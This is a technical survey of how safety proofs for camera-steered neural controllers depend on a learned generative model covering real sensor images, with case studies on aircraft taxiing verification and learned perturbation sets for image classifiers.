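# Testing whether a learned environment model covers reality when a safety proof depends on it

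## What the coverage assumption says and why a proof needs it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system cannot enter a bad state, such as an aircraft leaving the pavement while steering itself along a runway. A proof covers every run that the system's mathematical description allows, whereas testing covers only a sample of runs. For systems that steer by camera, the description is incomplete because nobody can write down every image the camera might return. One response is to train a surrogate, a learned generative model that stands in for a sensor or an environment inside a safety proof, and then prove the system safe against everything the surrogate can generate.

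Such a proof is about generated images. It applies to the real system only under the coverage assumption, which says that every real observation lies within a stated distance of something the surrogate can generate. Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that aims to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world around them, relies on a similar condition on a larger scale.

### The loop and its missing equation

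Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a camera-steered system as a loop. The system has a state, which for a taxiing aircraft is two numbers: its distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and the runway. A camera turns the state and the surroundings into an image. A neural controller turns the image into a steering angle φ, either directly or by estimating the state first. The dynamics, meaning the equations of motion, carry the aircraft to its next state, and the camera takes another picture. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give the taxiing dynamics as

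dp/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between front and back wheels is 5 m.

Everything in this loop except the camera has a formula. The dynamics can be written in one line, and the controller is a fixed network with known weights. The camera image depends on the state, but also on the light, the weather, the wear of the paint and the tyre marks on the tarmac. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but a direct specification would still have had to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues know of no established method for describing the range of real images a system might encounter.

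Some verification methods need no learned model, but they apply only in narrow cases. A verifier can take one real image and cover every image within a small pixel distance of it. However, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a distance wide enough to include that change would be too loose to be useful. The paper instead divides a simple scene into separate objects and calculates how each one moves and turns in the image. Mitra and colleagues describe a related method that builds the scene from triangles and computes what a pinhole camera would record; its largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour to analyse. Methods of this kind give true outer bounds for the scenes they describe, but someone has to describe the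 scene first, and glare and skid marks are hard to represent with triangles.

### A generator in place of the camera

The usual surrogate is a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN. Engineers train two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Both receive the state as a label, so the generator learns to produce the image the camera would capture in that state. The generator also receives a latent variable, an extra input that varies the image for a given state. Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network maps the state and latent variable to an action, and its input is four numbers, each with a known range, instead of 128 pixels.

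A network verifier takes a range for each input and computes a range that is certain to contain every output. The simplest method pushes intervals through the network one operation at a time. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and a unit that replaces negative values with zero turns that into an interval from 0 to 2. Thousands of such steps give an interval for the steering angle. This interval is usually wider than the true range, because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that two quantities may depend on the same input. Better methods use linear bounds instead of intervals, or split the input range into smaller cells and bound the output for each one separately.

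To prove safety, the verifier computes a reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from a given set of starting states. It begins with a box of starting states, bounds the actions over every state in the box and every allowed latent value, and applies the dynamics to the states and actions. This gives a new box containing every possible next state, and the verifier repeats the calculation from there. If no box touches the unsafe region, the surrogate system is safe over the period covered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes are larger than the true reachable set and may overlap the unsafe region only because of their extra size. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that this excess accumulates at every step.

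### The assumption, stated exactly

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, supply a convenient notation. Let h(s, ξ) be the image the real sensor returns in state s under real conditions ξ, such as lighting and weather, and let g(s, z) be the image the surrogate generates from the same state and a latent value z. Let d measure the distance between two images, and let δ be the tolerance, the largest distance the proof allows between a real observation and the nearest generated one. The coverage assumption is then:

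for every state s and every real condition ξ, there is a z in the allowed set with d(g(s, z), h(s, ξ)) ≤ δ.

The order of the quantifiers allows the matching z to differ for every state and condition. In the surrogate system of Akinwande and colleagues, z can take any value in its set at each step, so a real run is covered if each of its frames is. If the verifier instead held z fixed through a run, one value would have to match every frame, which is a stronger requirement. Because z can change at each step, the proof must also hold for sequences no camera would produce, such as one where the light jumps between noon and dusk from one frame to the next. The claim also includes the ranges of s and ξ. If the declared conditions exclude snow, a snowy image that the surrogate cannot reproduce is not a counterexample.

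Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state essentially this condition as their first assumption, with ε as the tolerance, and derive from it that safety transfers to the real system. They trained one generator for a flight simulator and another for a driving simulator, each on 20,000 labelled images, and adapted the second with 400 photographs from a miniature city. They report no measured ε for any of the three resulting generators. They write that, in practice, the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough model. The theorem assumes that the generator covers the camera, so an engineer has to judge whether it does. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, where no formal guarantee ties the surrogate to the camera it replaces.

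Control theory has a more general form of the coverage assumption. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if its reachable outputs include those of the real system at every time step in every test case. They cite a theorem that reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the real system. Covering the camera's images is sufficient once the proof allows for the tolerance, but it isn't necessary, because the surrogate may miss an image whose only effect is to send the aircraft somewhere the reachable set already includes.

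### What the tolerance costs the proof

A proof that ignores δ has a flaw, because the controller acts on the real image and the verifier has examined only a nearby one. Repairing it takes a bound on the controller's sensitivity. Write u(o) for the action the controller takes on image o, and suppose its output changes by at most K per unit of image distance. For any real image h(s, ξ), the coverage assumption supplies a z whose generated image lies within δ. Hence

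|u(h(s, ξ)) − u(g(s, z))| ≤ K · d(h(s, ξ), g(s, z)) ≤ Kδ.

If the verifier finds that the actions on generated images lie between a and b, the actions on real images lie between a − Kδ and b + Kδ. The verifier uses this wider range at every step. The proof then follows by induction. The real starting state is in the first box, and whenever the real state is in the current box, the real action is in the wider range, so the next real state is in the next box.

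The constant K has to hold on and around the generated images, because the generator may never produce the real image. Ma and colleagues avoid a single worst-case K by widening each generated image by ±ε and bounding the controller over the enlarged set. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, widen the action range directly, as above, but for a different mismatch. They replace an image-based controller with a simpler one that reads the state, and add a statistical bound on the difference between the two controllers' actions.

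As an invented example, let δ be 0.5 and K be 2 degrees of steering per unit of image distance, so the extra steering error Kδ is 1 degree. On the scale Katz and colleagues use, changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1, so a distance of 0.5 could be one pixel changing by half its range, or all 128 pixels changing by about 4 percent each. With v and L both equal to 5, the heading changes at a rate of tan φ, and near straight ahead one degree of steering adds 0.0175 radians per second, or about 1 degree of heading drift per second. If the error always fell on the same side and nothing corrected it, after ten seconds the aircraft would point 10 degrees off course and be about 4.4 metres to one side. A working controller steers back, and the verifier includes that correction in its calculation, but it must still allow for the extra degree in either direction at every step.

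Raising δ makes the coverage assumption easier to satisfy but the proof harder to complete. At δ = 10, the same controller would need an allowance of 20 degrees, and hardly any proof would succeed. So a tolerance means little until someone has run the proof with it included.

### Three versions of the claim

The formula above is the strongest version of the assumption, since it requires coverage of every observation. A weaker version requires coverage of most observations under some distribution: if states and conditions are drawn at random in a specified way, then with probability at least 1 − α some z brings the generated image within δ. Recall, the fraction of real observations that lie within a chosen distance of the surrogate's outputs, estimates this weaker version. A surrogate can cover 99 percent of observations and still cover none in low winter sun, if low sun makes up 1 percent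 of the data. A proof also concerns whole runs, and if each frame has an independent 1 percent chance of falling outside coverage, only about 37 percent of 100-frame runs are covered throughout. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng and colleagues address whole runs by scoring each sampled run by its largest action error at any step, then applying conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on calibration data into a bound that holds for a new example with a chosen probability. Their guarantee applies to a whole new run, provided it starts from the same distribution as the sampled runs.

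The remaining version still covers every observation but measures distance in the controller's action. It requires that for every s and ξ there is a z with |u(g(s, z)) − u(h(s, ξ))| ≤ η. The pixel version implies this one with η = Kδ, but the converse fails because the controller can steer the same way for two very different images. The induction uses only the action bound, so for a proof about one controller, it is enough to test this weaker version.

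Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, built a surrogate designed to match the controller's actions. It has no latent variable and generates one image per state, and they trained it with and without a penalty for causing the wrong action. On MountainCar, a simulated hill-climbing task, the penalty raised image error from 0.0023 to 0.0029 but reduced average action error from 0.248 to 0.018, for actions on a scale from −1 to 1. It also reduced the average deviation from real trajectories from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the state range. Because these are averages, they support only an average form of the action claim and don't measure the worst case. The evidence is also specific to one controller. When the team made the penalty a thousand times heavier than their usual setting, image error rose about fivefold on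 the same task while the trajectories stayed accurate. The surrogate still matched that controller's behavior but reproduced the camera images less accurately, so it has to be tested again if the controller is retrained.

### One gap against any number of passes

*Bridging Dimensions* calls a GAN's relation to reality a "major falsifiable assumption" of the proofs that use one. A single coverage gap, meaning a real observation that the surrogate cannot reproduce within the tolerance, falsifies the strongest version of this assumption. To confirm a gap, somebody must show that the image comes from the declared conditions, that it is paired with the correct state, and that no allowed z produces an image within δ of it. A search that finds no match may have missed one. Katz and colleagues therefore treat finding the nearest generated image as an optimisation problem for a network verifier, which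 can bound the minimum distance over the whole latent range. Confirming that an image is covered is easier, because it takes only one matching z.

A confirmed gap removes the premise that let the proof apply to the real aircraft, but it does not show that the aircraft will leave the runway. The engineer can raise δ and rerun the proof, narrow the declared conditions, or retrain the surrogate. The other versions of the assumption may still hold if the miss falls within the permitted fraction or the controller steers correctly on that image anyway.

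Passing tests cannot prove the coverage assumption, because states and conditions vary continuously and any finite test leaves some of them untested. Lützow and Althoff say that reachset conformance can be checked on given samples but not proven in general. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) requires containment only for a finite collection of test cases and adds a statistical guarantee, in effect replacing the first version of the claim with the second. The number of samples such a guarantee needs has to be calculated separately.

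An added smoothness assumption can extend test results to the untested cases between them. Suppose the distance to the nearest generated image changes by at most M per unit of change in state and conditions, and every possible case lies within r of a tested one. Then the largest distance anywhere is at most the largest distance tested plus M × r. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) bounds the error of a perception network in this way, using training errors, a rate of change and the density of the data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) also relies on local smoothness of the unknown process that forms the images. For an outdoor camera, the difficulty is estimating M, which is a property of the real world and can be made very large by a shadow's edge or a sudden reflection. Conditions such as rubber marks on a runway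 also have no obvious scale on which to measure r.

Coverage requires each real image to have a generated one near it, and realistic samples are not evidence of this. They show only fidelity, which means that each generated image has a real one near it. A generator that returned the same perfect photograph of a dry runway at noon for every state would pass any inspection for realism but cover no wet runway. Adding implausible images to a full set of plausible ones leaves the proof sound but makes it less likely to succeed, since the controller must cope with the implausible images too. GAN training tends towards poor coverage because a generator can settle on a small subset of images that the discriminator accepts as real. One of the runway generators of Katz and colleagues appeared to do this, drawing only the stretches between the painted dashes.

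## Aircraft taxiing with a generated camera view

Katz and colleagues proved that a neural controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway for every image their generator can produce. Theirs was the first proof of this kind to report a measure of coverage. They measured how close the generated images come to those a simulated camera takes. This showed that the generator left out the dashes, but the proof did not use the results.

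### The camera, the controller and the surrogate

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B in X-Plane, a flight simulator with realistic graphics. A camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. The original version of the controller and its image processing come from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). The processing crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey and divides it into 128 square boxes. Each box becomes one pixel whose value is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in the box. The processing then shifts all 128 values by the same amount so that their mean is 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

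This processing makes the coverage assumption easier to satisfy because the surrogate has to match only the processed images. For example, it doesn't have to reproduce a change that brightens every pixel equally, since the last step removes that change. A shadow across one side of the runway, however, still changes the processed image.

A small network uses the 128 pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and the angles in degrees. If the network correctly estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and parallel to the centre line, the rule steers it back towards the line at an angle of 3.7 degrees.

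Katz and colleagues trained the surrogate on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Each image came with its p and θ, but the state does not include the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines where the dashes appear. The surrogate's two latent variables therefore have to account for the dashes and anything else that differs between images of the same state.

The first generator was a large convolutional GAN, too big for a network verifier to analyse. Katz and colleagues distilled it into a much smaller network, which they trained to output the same image as the large one for the same state and latent values. They also trained a small network in the usual adversarial way, directly against a discriminator, and this was the network that lost the dashes.

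The training methods explain the difference in results. A discriminator can classify a stretch of runway between two dashes as real, whereas distillation gives the small network a target image for every latent value, so omitting a dash increases its error. However, the small network also learns any omission in the large generator, because it is not trained on the original images.

### From 16,384 cells to a guarantee

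Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid of 16,384 cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), which re-analysed the same system, gives the grid's extent as 11 metres to either side of the centre line and 30 degrees of heading either way. Each cell is therefore about 17 centimetres wide and covers about half a degree of heading. For each cell, the verifier computes a box of possible next states, and the analysis treats every cell that the box touches as a possible successor.

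Both guarantees come from this map of successors. To find the safe states, the analysis marks all cells more than 10 metres from the centre line, where the aircraft has left the runway. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until no more cells qualify. An aircraft that starts in any unmarked cell never leaves the runway. According to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, the guarantee holds for any starting position across the runway if the heading error is small enough.

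For the other guarantee, the analysis works forwards from all states within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the runway's direction. The set of cells the aircraft might occupy shrinks towards the centre and then stops changing, after which the surrogate system cannot leave it. Katz and colleagues reported in 2021 that this takes 16 seconds, but a plot that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduce from the 2022 journal version shows 20 seconds.

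Two re-analyses show how much the result depends on the method of calculation. When Cai and colleagues repeated the original method, the set settled at 661 cells after 22 seconds. Their own method, which combines two control steps into one network and tracks how the steering depends on the state, reduced the final set to 240 cells, so nearly two thirds of the original set was excess from loose bounds. Their method took about 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for a one-step version. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues varied the control rate instead. With a fixed-rate method, they could verify 90 percent of the state space at one steering decision a second, 76 percent at ten and none at a hundred.

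These margins matter for coverage because any allowance for the tolerance reduces them. Cai and colleagues found that either doubling the side length of the grid cells or using a controller with less training made the original method fail to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. A wider range of steering angles in every cell would similarly make the proof harder.

### How the recall measure works

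Katz and colleagues used recall to estimate how much of the camera's output their generator can produce. The calculation starts with one simulator image o and its state s. A verifier searches the latent range for the closest generated image and returns the distance

r(o) = min over allowed z of ‖g(s, z) − o‖.

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The result is relevant to the coverage assumption only if the search keeps s fixed at the state where the image was taken. An image generated for an aircraft 3 metres further left is not a valid match, however similar it looks.

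*ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes a fast way to carry out this search. The program takes a box of inputs and computes a simple geometric shape that contains every image those inputs can produce. It then calculates the distance from o to the shape, and no image from the box can be closer than that. The program also generates the image at the centre of the box, and the best match must be at least as close to o as that image. It then splits the most promising box in two and repeats the calculation, discarding any box that cannot beat the best match so far. By default it stops when the lower and upper limits on the smallest distance differ by less than 0.0001.

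If the program returns 0.8, no allowed input can produce an image appreciably closer than that, so the search can confirm a coverage gap. Recall metrics for image generators usually compare two finite samples, so they cannot rule out a closer image. The method works here because the generator has few inputs, and Strong and colleagues expect it to scale poorly with more inputs.

Katz and colleagues repeated the search for every image and plotted the cumulative distribution of the distances. The curve's height at a radius δ is the recall at that radius, which is the fraction of images with r(o) ≤ δ. For example, if four images had distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, recall would be 50 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 75 percent at a radius of 1.

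The curves show that, of the two small generators, the distilled network came within a given distance of more images than the adversarially trained one. A generator that never draws dashes can't closely match an image with a dash in view, so those images have large distances.

### From the recall curve to the proof

This test used the training images, which is reasonable for detecting mode dropping, by definition a failure to reproduce part of the training data. It gives weaker evidence about new images, and none about conditions missing from the training set. Two years later, Katz's thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), still describes recall on the training data as the step that validates the generator. Held-out images would have been easy to obtain, because the simulator can render as many as needed.

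The sample was also too small to check the generator in every cell the proof covers. There are 16,384 cells, and 10,000 images can fall in at most 10,000 of them, which leaves at least 6,384 with no image. Neighbouring cells probably look much alike, but using images from one cell to check the generator in the next requires a smoothness assumption that neither the proof nor the recall measure provides.

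Katz and colleagues did not set a radius at which a match counts as good enough. Without one, the curve can be used to rank two generators but not to show that either is adequate. An adequate radius depends on how far an image can change before the controller steers dangerously, and Julian and colleagues had already studied this for the earlier controller. Their method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that ends in failure. At each step, a network verifier calculates the disturbance that changes the steering most without altering any pixel by more than a fixed limit.

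With two possible disturbances at each step, the search found no failure at a limit of 0.027, or 2.7 percent of the range from black to white. At 0.028 it found a sequence of 26 steps that took the aircraft off the taxiway. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. Even if a surrogate reproduced every simulator image perfectly, a proof that allowed for a tolerance of 0.32 would have to cover every disturbed image in the failing run, so no sound method could prove the controller safe from that starting point.

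The recall curve in Katz's thesis defence extends to a distance of 2.5, about eight times the estimate of 0.32. On this estimate, a proof could use only the radii at the far left of the curve, where recall is lowest. The estimate does not transfer exactly, because Katz and colleagues used a different steering rule from Julian and colleagues. It is still the best available indication of scale, and it suggests that high recall at a radius of 1 or 2 would do little for the proof.

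The proof also left out the remaining distance between real and generated images. Its steering bounds apply to the generator's exact outputs, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. Strong and colleagues describe a "noise buffer" that could account for this distance. The verifier adds a set of allowed disturbances to the generator's output before passing it to the controller, so the bounds also hold for nearby images. They introduce the buffer as protection against adversarial attacks, but the same calculation would account for a coverage tolerance. They expect the calculation to become slow as the buffer or the controller grows, and their experiments do not include a buffer.

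An easier check would have been to run the controller on each image and on its closest generated match, which the verifier had already found, and compare the steering. Julian and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in steering could be small even where the pixel distance is large. When they sampled disturbances at random, with a limit of 0.035 per pixel, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centre line. Errors in a generator may behave more like random disturbances than like ones chosen to mislead the controller. If so, a tolerance measured in degrees of steering would reduce the proof's margin much less than one measured in pixels.

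Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1 but ran the proof only for values between −0.8 and 0.8, because images from the edges of the range contained artefacts. This cut removes 36 percent of the area of the latent square, and some of the excluded images may have been the closest matches to real ones. Although a controller should not have to handle images that no camera would take, keeping them would only have made the proof harder, whereas excluding them can leave gaps in coverage. A recall figure applies to the proof only if the search for matches stays within the narrower range.

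Both later analyses kept the limit of 0.8. Cai and colleagues say that extensions such as wider latent ranges, more latent variables, sharper images and systems with more state variables will need faster verification.

### Morning light, shadows and crossing runways

Tests of related taxiing networks in X-Plane suggest what a surrogate trained on one short stretch of runway could leave out. They can show which changes in the scene affect this kind of controller. They use simulated images as the reference, as Katz and colleagues did, so they cannot reveal differences between the simulator and a real airport.

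Julian and colleagues first ran simulations in ordinary conditions, 100 in each of four kinds of cloud, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centre line, and the heading error was below 2 degrees in all 400 runs. The stress test later exposed a weakness that these runs had not revealed. When they replayed a failing sequence from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only on runs that crossed the centre line between two dashes. Whether a dash is in view therefore affects safety, and a surrogate that omits either images with a dash or images without one misrepresents the controller's behaviour.

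Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied the same aircraft, runway and steering rule without a generator. They added the position along the runway to the state, rendered a simulator image at each of about a million grid points, and computed which starting states lead off the runway. In the morning, the set of unsafe starts changed with the aircraft's position along the runway. Many failures began near the runway's edges, with the aircraft facing outwards and little of the runway in view. One runway marking misled the network in the morning but not at night. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), shows a morning run in which the network steers the aircraft off the runway.

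These failures do not contradict the proof, because the network in both studies is a different controller that reads full-size colour images, and because a grid of samples only approximates the set of unsafe states. But they show that position and time of day can determine whether a taxiing network is safe. The two-number state used by Katz and colleagues includes neither, so their surrogate could represent such effects only through its latent variables, and only if the training images contained them.

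Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the widest range of conditions. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, without being told in advance which images Boeing had used to train it. They simulated over 4,000 runs at random times between 6 am and 6 pm, with varying clouds and rain, starting anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of runs, and in 9.1 percent it left the runway. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, every failing run they repeated met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's errors in estimating these values from the images.

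TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway near a junction where another runway interrupted the painted lines. It also did poorly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

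This list would have been hard to guess beforehand. Julian and colleagues had named skid marks as a feature of real taxiways that a controller should handle, but when Fremont and colleagues drew a tyre mark on the runway, it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. An engineer choosing the conditions for a surrogate by intuition might include tyre marks and forget the shadow. However, the two networks differ, so a mark that barely affects one could still cause errors in the other.

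Fremont and colleagues then retrained TaxiNet on images drawn from the whole range of conditions. The best version met the requirement in 86 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 percent. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centre line near the junction, even after the testers added more images of it. A surrogate trained on 200 metres of runway without a junction would contain no such images. The omission would not lower its recall on its own training data, and a proof based on it would not cover the junction.

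## Learned sets of image changes tested on held-out pairs

Katz and colleagues measured coverage on their training images. A year earlier, in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) had measured a similar distance on held-out data, meaning real examples reserved for testing. They worked on image classifiers rather than steering. A classifier should give a street sign the same label in sunshine, fog or blur. Proving that it does requires a description of every foggy or blurred version of the photograph, and Wong and Kolter learned this description from examples.

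### A generator trained on pairs

Each training example is a pair: an original image x and a changed version x̃ of it. The generator g takes the original and a latent code z, and returns a changed version of the original. Wong and Kolter treat everything it can produce from a ball of codes as the set of possible changes:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ρ}.

The original image takes the place of the aircraft's state in the runway surrogate, and the code accounts for everything else that varies.

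The generator g is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder. In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. In the conditional variational version, the encoder receives both the original and the changed image of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes that describe the change. The decoder receives the original and one code drawn from this distribution, and its output should match the changed image. A third network, called the prior, receives only the original and outputs the distribution of codes to expect when the change is unknown.

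Training reduces both the decoder's error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the encoder's cloud and the prior's. Without this penalty for mismatch, the encoder could scatter its codes so widely that no ball of moderate size would hold them. As with the distilled runway generator, leaving out a kind of change increases the training error, because every pair has its own target image.

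Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. The necessary subset property holds for a pair, with error δ, if S(x) contains an image within distance δ of x̃. This is the coverage assumption applied to a single observation. The sufficient likelihood property requires real changes to be probable. The probability density that the decoder assigns to x̃, averaged over random codes from the ball, must reach a stated threshold. This property matters to someone who uses random samples as extra training data. A safety proof needs only the necessary subset property, because the proof covers every code in the ball, however improbable.

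### Searching the ball

To measure the error for a held-out pair, Wong and Kolter search the ball for the code whose image is closest to x̃. They start from the encoder's code for the pair, moving it to the edge of the ball if it lies outside. They then take 50 steps of gradient descent, each adjusting the code in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

The error for any code the search tries is an upper limit on the smallest possible error. The search may stop at a local minimum and overstate the smallest error, so it cannot confirm a coverage gap as the runway verifier could. However, that verifier's method would probably be too slow for codes with a hundred or more dimensions.

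The size of the ball also affects the result. Wong and Kolter chose the smallest ball that contained the centre of the encoder's distribution for every pair in a separate validation set. They preferred to err towards a larger ball, since one that was too small would leave out real changes.

### What the training loss guarantees

Wong and Kolter also prove that good training implies good coverage. For one pair, let E be the decoder's squared error, averaged over the encoder's cloud. Let Kᵢ be twice the KL divergence in latent dimension i, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. The theorem says that some code within radius

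ρ = B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

generates an image whose squared error is at most E/(1 − α). The factor B depends on the Kᵢ and falls to 1 as they shrink to zero.

The proof begins with the central part of the encoder's cloud, which holds a fraction 1 − α of the probability. If every code there had an error above E/(1 − α), those codes alone would push the average above E, which is a contradiction. So at least one of them has an error of at most E/(1 − α). The KL divergence then limits how far the encoder's cloud can lie from the prior's and how much wider it can be, which gives the radius.

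The ball in the theorem can be larger than the one used in practice. The generator for the MNIST test described below has 128 latent dimensions and an average KL divergence of 22.2. With α at one half, the formula gives a radius of at least 23 for a pair with that divergence, but Wong and Kolter used a ball of radius 14. The theorem does not guarantee a close match inside the smaller ball, so the evidence for coverage there comes from the search.

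A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes E and Kᵢ are small for the pair in question. An engineer can check this for any pair already collected, but not for a kind of change that nobody has photographed. For example, low training error on fog and blur does not bound the error for a muddy lens.

### Three experiments and their units

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The third dataset has photographs of indoor scenes, with each scene under 25 different lightings. The table gives the average errors on held-out pairs.

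| Data | Real changes | Latent radius | Error at the encoder's code | Error after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, scaling and shifting | 14 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 kinds of corruption | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Indoor scenes | Changes of lighting | 17 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Wong and Kolter report headline errors of 0.11, 0.005 and 0.006. For MNIST, using the encoder's code without the search would have overstated the error by a factor of more than two. For CIFAR-10, the search ended at a slightly worse code than it started from, probably because its fixed-length steps overshot the best point, and the headline figure matches the starting code's error.

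Each figure is the squared pixel difference, averaged over the pixels of an image and then over the test pairs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical pixel is off by √0.005, or about 7 percent of the range. The runway study uses Euclidean distance instead. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an error of 0.005 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(3,072 × 0.005), or about 3.9.

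The MNIST figures seem to be on a different scale. In another MNIST test, Wong and Kolter changed every pixel by up to 0.3, and the error after the search was between 0.25 and 0.27. On a scale from 0 to 1, returning the original digit would give an error of at most 0.3², or 0.09. Engineers often divide MNIST pixels by their standard deviation, about 0.31, and noise spread evenly between -0.3 and 0.3 would then have a mean square of about 0.32. If the test used that scale, the 0.11 for rotated digits corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10 percent of the original range.

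Even on a common scale, the errors would not be comparable across datasets. A digit is a few bright strokes on black, so a slightly misplaced stroke produces large errors at a few pixels, while a small lighting error changes a whole photograph slightly. Comparing each error with that of a random sample from the same ball is more informative. Random samples had average errors of 0.54 for MNIST, 0.029 for CIFAR-10 and 0.049 for the indoor scenes, and the best match was about five, six and eight times closer, respectively.

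### A test with a known answer

The MNIST test is the most informative of the three because the true set of changes is known, whereas nobody knows which other changes could have occurred in the photographs. Wong and Kolter rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. A perfect generator would score zero, so the whole error of 0.11 comes from the generator or the search.

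A known set also lets a tester create any true example. They could check the largest digit at the steepest angle in the corner of the frame, or cover the whole range of rotations, sizes and positions with a fine grid and look for the worst match. Wong and Kolter sampled at random and reported the average, so their result does not rule out a gap at such an extreme.

They used the known set to test how much data the generator needs. The error was 0.10 with one changed version of each digit for training, 0.10 with five, and 0.11 with an unlimited supply, so a shortage of pairs does not explain the remaining error.

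The true set is also known in the noise test, and one line of mathematics describes it exactly, but the autoencoder did not learn it well. If the pixels were rescaled as described above, the squared error of the best generated image was only about a fifth lower than that of the unchanged digit. A low error on one family of changes is therefore weak evidence that the error will be low on another.

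### New photographs, new scenes and new corruptions

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained on 600,000 corrupted images and tested on 120,000 more. The test photographs were new, but they had the same 12 corruptions at the same severity, including fog, snow, motion blur and heavy compression. A low average error could also hide a poor result on one corruption. If the generator reproduced 11 corruptions perfectly and had an error of 0.06 on the twelfth, the average would still be 0.005.

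The lighting dataset has about a thousand scenes, of which 30 were used only for testing. The error of 0.006 is therefore evidence that the generator can relight a room that was not in its training data. The error rose only to 0.009 with 16 times as many pixels. But 30 scenes are a small sample of rooms, however many lightings each one has, and the test did not include new kinds of lighting.

Wong and Kolter also tested classifiers on three new corruptions: Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. A classifier trained against the worst images in the learned set labelled 89.9 percent of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 68.1 percent for ordinary training. This test measured the classifier's accuracy, not the generator's coverage, because a classifier can correctly label an image that the generator cannot reproduce. The original of each corrupted image was available,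 so the same search could have measured coverage directly.

### From learned changes to certificates

Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to certify classifiers by randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to the latent code thousands of times and takes the most common label. The size of the majority gives a radius within which the label cannot change, with a small chance of error. For CIFAR-10, the best classifier had certificates out to a radius of 3.9 for 39.4 percent of test images, and out to 10.2 for none of them.

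The coverage error of 0.005 applies to a ball of radius 28, about seven times the radius of 3.9. A ball of radius 3.9 contains the encoder's codes for only half of the corrupted images, and even a ball of radius 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow. The certificates also apply only to the generator's exact outputs and don't allow for the measured error.

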